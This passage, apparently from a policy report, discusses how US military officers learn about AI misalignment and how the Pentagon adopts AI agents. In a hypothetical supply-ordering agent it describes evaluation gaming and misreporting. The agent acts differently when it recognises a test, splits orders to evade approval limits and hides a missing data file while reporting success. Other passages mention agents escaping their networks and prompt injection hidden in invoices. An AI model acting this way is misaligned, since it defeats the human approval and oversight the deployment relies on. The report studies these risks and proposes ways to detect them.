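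This suggests that officers share responsibility for handling misalignment with the laboratories. The company decides how to train the model, but on a classified network, officers decide what the agent can access, which task it gets and who monitors it. The company may not be able to see what the agent does there. An agent that breaks out of its assigned network to finish a maintenance job faster would be a near-term failure, and the unit that gave it access would be accountable. Tests designed after the Patriot accidents would be a good start, but an agent, unlike a timing error, may behave differently when engineers are testing it.

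If officers have neglected misalignment mainly because it was not their job, they will probably start writing about it as agents enter service. It is too early to tell from the journals whether this is happening, because the escapes became public only in the summer of 2026 and a refereed article can take a year to appear. Articles about agents published in 2027 will be better evidence, especially if they examine how an agent might get around an order as well as how much time it saves.

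## What does this suggest about decisions to adopt AI?

What officers learn about AI risk can affect adoption only if some of them later have the power to buy, test, limit or reject AI systems. Civilians make many of the largest adoption decisions. Nobody seems to have studied whether learning about misalignment changed officers' decisions, so the link between education and adoption is a hypothesis.

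### Who decides

The president and the defense secretary decide how fast the armed forces should adopt AI, while Congress funds it and can demand tests or reports. In October 2026, President Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force." Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so its influence will depend largely on the posts its leaders already hold.

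One of them, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In August 2025 the department put its chief AI office under his, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI office had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Under the 2023 directive, Michael, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve new autonomous weapons before formal development, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The weapons need approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition in Michael's place. The vice chairman is the only serving officer among the four.

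AI that is not a weapon does not go through that review. A program manager writes the contract, and a security official formally accepts the risk of connecting the system to a network by signing an authorization to operate. A commander then decides whether the unit will use the system, what the system can access and who checks its work. Many program managers and nearly all commanders are officers, so education is more likely to affect these decisions.

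Weapons testers are supposed to find faults before commanders encounter them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number was back up to 45 by September. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one fiscal year, partly because some had finished testing or the department had canceled them. There are now nearly four programs per position, up from about two before the cuts. The GAO found a greater risk of undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

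Hegseth defended this trade-off at the National War College in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That is a serious argument, because a unit that waits four years for a jammer may lose soldiers in the meantime. But a fault that testers miss becomes an operational risk for the unit that receives the weapon.

### The "AI-first" strategy

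In a memo dated January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Department of War (2026) to become an "AI-first" force. One of the memo's seven main projects is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution." Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers," along with contracting and hiring rules. Michael was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's ethical principles for AI are policy rather than statute, so in principle the board could waive those too.

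Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI safety, accepting "imperfect alignment" would mean accepting systems that may pursue the wrong goals. He may have meant something more ordinary, such as acting before every office agrees, because elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that match each other. Basumallik and colleagues took the line as a sign that the department will favor speed when it weighs the burdens of security rules. Either way, a program manager in a hurry could quote the line to justify fielding a questionable AI agent.

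Congress set a much slower schedule for checking the models. Under the defense authorization act for 2026, a new team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing them, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A model released today could be in service by early January 2027, about a year before that deadline, and a newer model might replace it before anyone had assessed it. The act also counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful agent that serves a planning staff of 40 would not qualify.

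The strategy also gives commands a reason to use AI whether or not it helps them. Future funding for AI systems will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions, and exercises without meaningful AI use face a budget review. By June 2026, 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). That is about half the workforce Hegseth wanted to reach. Usage is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether staff catch the models' bad answers.

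### How Maven became hard to give up

Units can also come to depend on an AI system gradually. The Pentagon established Maven in 2017 to find objects in images and video. Before 2026, units such as the 18th Airborne Corps were using the later Maven Smart System for targeting, with about 20 people. Kahn and colleagues compare their performance to that of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, when it had once taken hours or days.

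Needing 20 people instead of 2,000 is an enormous saving, but it is hard to reverse. If a commander stopped trusting the software during a war, the other 1,980 people would be working elsewhere, and many would be out of practice. A staff of 20 also has fewer people who might notice that a building on the target list is now a school. Maven recommends targets and people approve the strikes, so the reviews for autonomous weapons probably never applied to it. An officer's education would have been most useful years before the war, when units were deciding how many people to keep and which checks to still do by hand.

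### The dispute with Anthropic

Political leaders, company executives and judges made the main decisions in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The dispute came to a head in February 2026, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In April a federal court denied the company's motion to lift the designation. On May 1 the department announced agreements with leading AI companies for its classified networks, according to sources cited in a July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

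In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The government had argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

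In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. This leaves more to commanders' judgment, because many lawful uses are unwise. For example, letting an AI agent edit the log of its own actions would probably be legal. Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented that, but a supplier with more freedom to set conditions might have. If suppliers cannot refuse unwise uses, officers need to know enough to refuse them.

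### A committee on AGI

The same defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. The section does not define AGI. DefenseScoop (2025) used a definition from IBM when it reported on the provision.

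Officers would have a strong voice on this committee. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chairs it with the deputy defense secretary, and generals and admirals hold seven of the 13 posts that Congress named. The committee's duties include studying how advanced AI would affect doctrine and training, and assessing whether people could override such AI, which comes close to the risk of loss of control.

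It is unclear whether the committee has done anything. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed or had met, though the department did not have to announce either. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth about the committee in March, stressing competition with China and asking for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. Even if the department met the April deadline, the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027.

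The unclassified part of that report must be public, so outsiders should soon see how the department thinks about advanced AI. It would be a good sign if the committee distinguished systems that break down from systems that work well toward the wrong goal, and recommended different tests for each. An amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June proposed a more permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the department.

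### Where a lesson could change a decision

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reports that dozens of current and former officials put the chance of losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of those surveyed had worked in the Defense Department, though not necessarily as officers. But a person can take this risk seriously without knowing what to ask about a particular piece of software.

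For a lesson to change an adoption decision, an officer would have to remember it years later, recognize that it applied, get an accurate answer from the supplier or the testers, and have the authority to act on that answer. If each step independently had a 50% chance of happening, the lesson would make a difference about one time in 16. Better teaching could help officers remember the lesson and recognize when it applies. Getting an accurate answer depends on testers, whose numbers have fallen, and having the authority to act depends on superiors who may regard a delay as a blocker.

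The experiment with West Point cadets comes closest to showing that education helps. But the cadets were deciding whether to accept advice about the shape of an airplane, and Kahn and colleagues could not prove that training explained the cadets' better results. A war college could run a more relevant test by giving the same fictional purchase file to two groups of officers, only one of which had taken a lesson on misalignment. The file would describe an agent with excellent scores and include, deep in an annex, the log of a run in which it worked around a restriction. Researchers would count how many officers in each group approved the agent, limited its access or asked for another test.

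Records of real purchases would be better still. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies to collect lessons from buying AI and apply them to later purchases. If agencies also recorded who asked for which tests, researchers could check whether officers from colleges that taught the subject asked different questions.

### An agent that orders supplies

The appendix to the U.S. Air Force's 2025 doctrine note contains questions that an officer could use in such a review, covering data quality, untested conditions, tampering and the loss of human skill. Suppose a wing has an AI agent that drafts all its supply orders and issues any under $10,000 without approval. The table gives examples of what an officer might find by asking about each topic in this case.

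| Subject | What the officer might find |
|---|---|
| Data | The agent learned from peacetime orders, so it buys too few tires for a wing that is about to triple its flights. |
| Untested conditions | Nobody has tried it with a port closed, or with two bases asking for the last spare engine. |
| Tampering | The agent reads invoices, and an enemy could hide instructions in one. |
| Human skill | Only two sergeants can still place orders by hand, and one of them retires in the spring. |

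An officer who fixed all four problems would make the agent much safer. The appendix also raises the possibility of a system pursuing the wrong goal. To find out whether this agent does, the officer would probably look at its test results, which are reliable only if the agent behaves the same way in service as it did in testing.

An AI agent that behaves well in testing might not behave the same way in service. For example, engineers might run 500 practice orders with invented part numbers. The agent recognizes the orders as a test and correctly sends every order of $10,000 or more to a person for approval. In service, where the part numbers are real, it splits an $18,000 order into two $9,000 orders, which don't need approval, so that the parts arrive sooner.

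The agent could also conceal a problem by leaving it out of a report. If the file listing a base's stock is missing, the agent might use last month's figures, issue the orders and report that the job is complete. The officer would not have caught this by asking about the data earlier, because the file was there when the officer checked.

By late 2026, AI laboratories had found in tests that their own models sometimes left obstacles out of their reports or showed signs of recognizing an evaluation. A supply agent built on such a model might behave better or worse, depending on its instructions and any further training.

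The officer could check for the missing-file problem in an afternoon by removing a needed file from 20 practice runs and counting how many of the agent's reports mentioned that it was missing. It is harder to detect whether the agent recognizes tests, because the practice orders would have to look completely real. It may be easier to examine what the agent does in service. A sergeant could search a month of orders for pairs sent to the same supplier on the same day that total $10,000 or more. Some pairs would be legitimate, but a sudden increase after the tests ended would be worth investigating.

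### Too much confidence, or a sudden ban

If the officer checked only the four subjects in the table, the supply agent would pass. After three good months, the wing commander might raise its limit to $100,000. This would be overconfident fielding if nobody had tested the agent at that limit. Another sign of overconfidence would be a command that installs a new model and relies on the old model's test results, which is tempting when new models are supposed to arrive within 30 days.

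Outsiders can follow at least one indicator. Congress now requires the department to report any waiver of its review process for autonomous weapons within 30 days, with an unclassified explanation. There might be good reasons for a rise in waivers during a war, but if waivers continued long after the emergency, they would be stronger evidence of overconfidence.

The opposite mistake is to abandon useful AI abruptly after an incident. If the agent conceals a shortage of parts and half the wing's aircraft cannot fly in a crisis, headquarters might ban every AI system in the command, including one that has forecast the weather accurately for years. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Lushenko found that officers sometimes support AI they do not trust, and such support could collapse quickly.

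A broad halt is sometimes justified. When an aircraft crashes, an air force may ground every plane of the same type until it finds the cause. Wings that use the same model may share its fault, so stopping all their agents for a week would be prudent. The ban would look excessive if it covered software unrelated to the agent, or if it continued after engineers had fixed the fault. If staff began using unapproved chatbots on their own phones, that would also be a sign that the ban had gone too far.

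For now, the pressure is mostly toward overconfidence. Hegseth told senators that the department was integrating AI "at every potential echelon" so that it could respond faster, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. But fielding AI overconfidently makes a serious incident more likely, so the same command could make both mistakes within a year. If the command had cut its staff the way Maven's users did, it would also have few people left to do the work by hand.

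### What better teaching would cost

The easiest way to introduce officers to misalignment is a guest talk. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a talk that Jim Mitre of RAND gave in a defense speaker series in June 2025. Mitre's fourth problem was that AGI might act independently and diverge from its intended purpose. The others included a sudden shift in power and easier access to weapons of mass destruction. He warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. An audience could learn from such a talk that misalignment is a danger, but probably not how to look for it in an AI supply agent.

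Other options would take more time. Several adapt the teaching proposals and exercises described earlier. The hours in the table are rough assumptions.

| Option | Time per student | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A guest talk | 1 hour | Students get no practice. |
| One or two lessons, as Ward proposed for AI in general | 2 to 4 hours | Another subject loses the time, and instructors must learn this one. |
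| An exercise with a flawed AI agent | 4 hours | Someone has to build the agent and provide a safe network for it. |
| A session in CAPSTONE, the course for new generals and admirals | 2 hours | The course lasts only five weeks. |
| A special area of emphasis for all the joint colleges | Each college decides | An office must draft the learning outcomes, and the Joint Staff must check compliance for three years. |

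The Army War College has about 384 resident students, so an exercise run in seminars of 16 would need 24 groups, each with an instructor who knew what the agent was doing wrong. Training those instructors would probably cost more than the software. Congress may already have provided for the safe network, because the 2026 defense act also set up a task force to promote AI "sandboxes," isolated systems where people of any skill level can experiment without affecting real operations.

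The cost of training everyone who needs it is much harder to estimate, because the department has not fully identified which jobs belong to its AI workforce. It told the GAO in August 2024 that it would assign codes to those jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. A year later, it had not sent the GAO any further information.

CAPSTONE would reach powerful officers soonest, since some of its students will later hold posts like those on the steering committee. The exercise would probably teach the most, because officers would have to find the split orders and the missing file themselves. A college could first try the exercise for one afternoon in an elective with 16 students, then compare how they and 16 classmates outside the elective handle the fictional purchase file a few months later. With so few students, only a large difference would be convincing, but the trial would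 take little class time.
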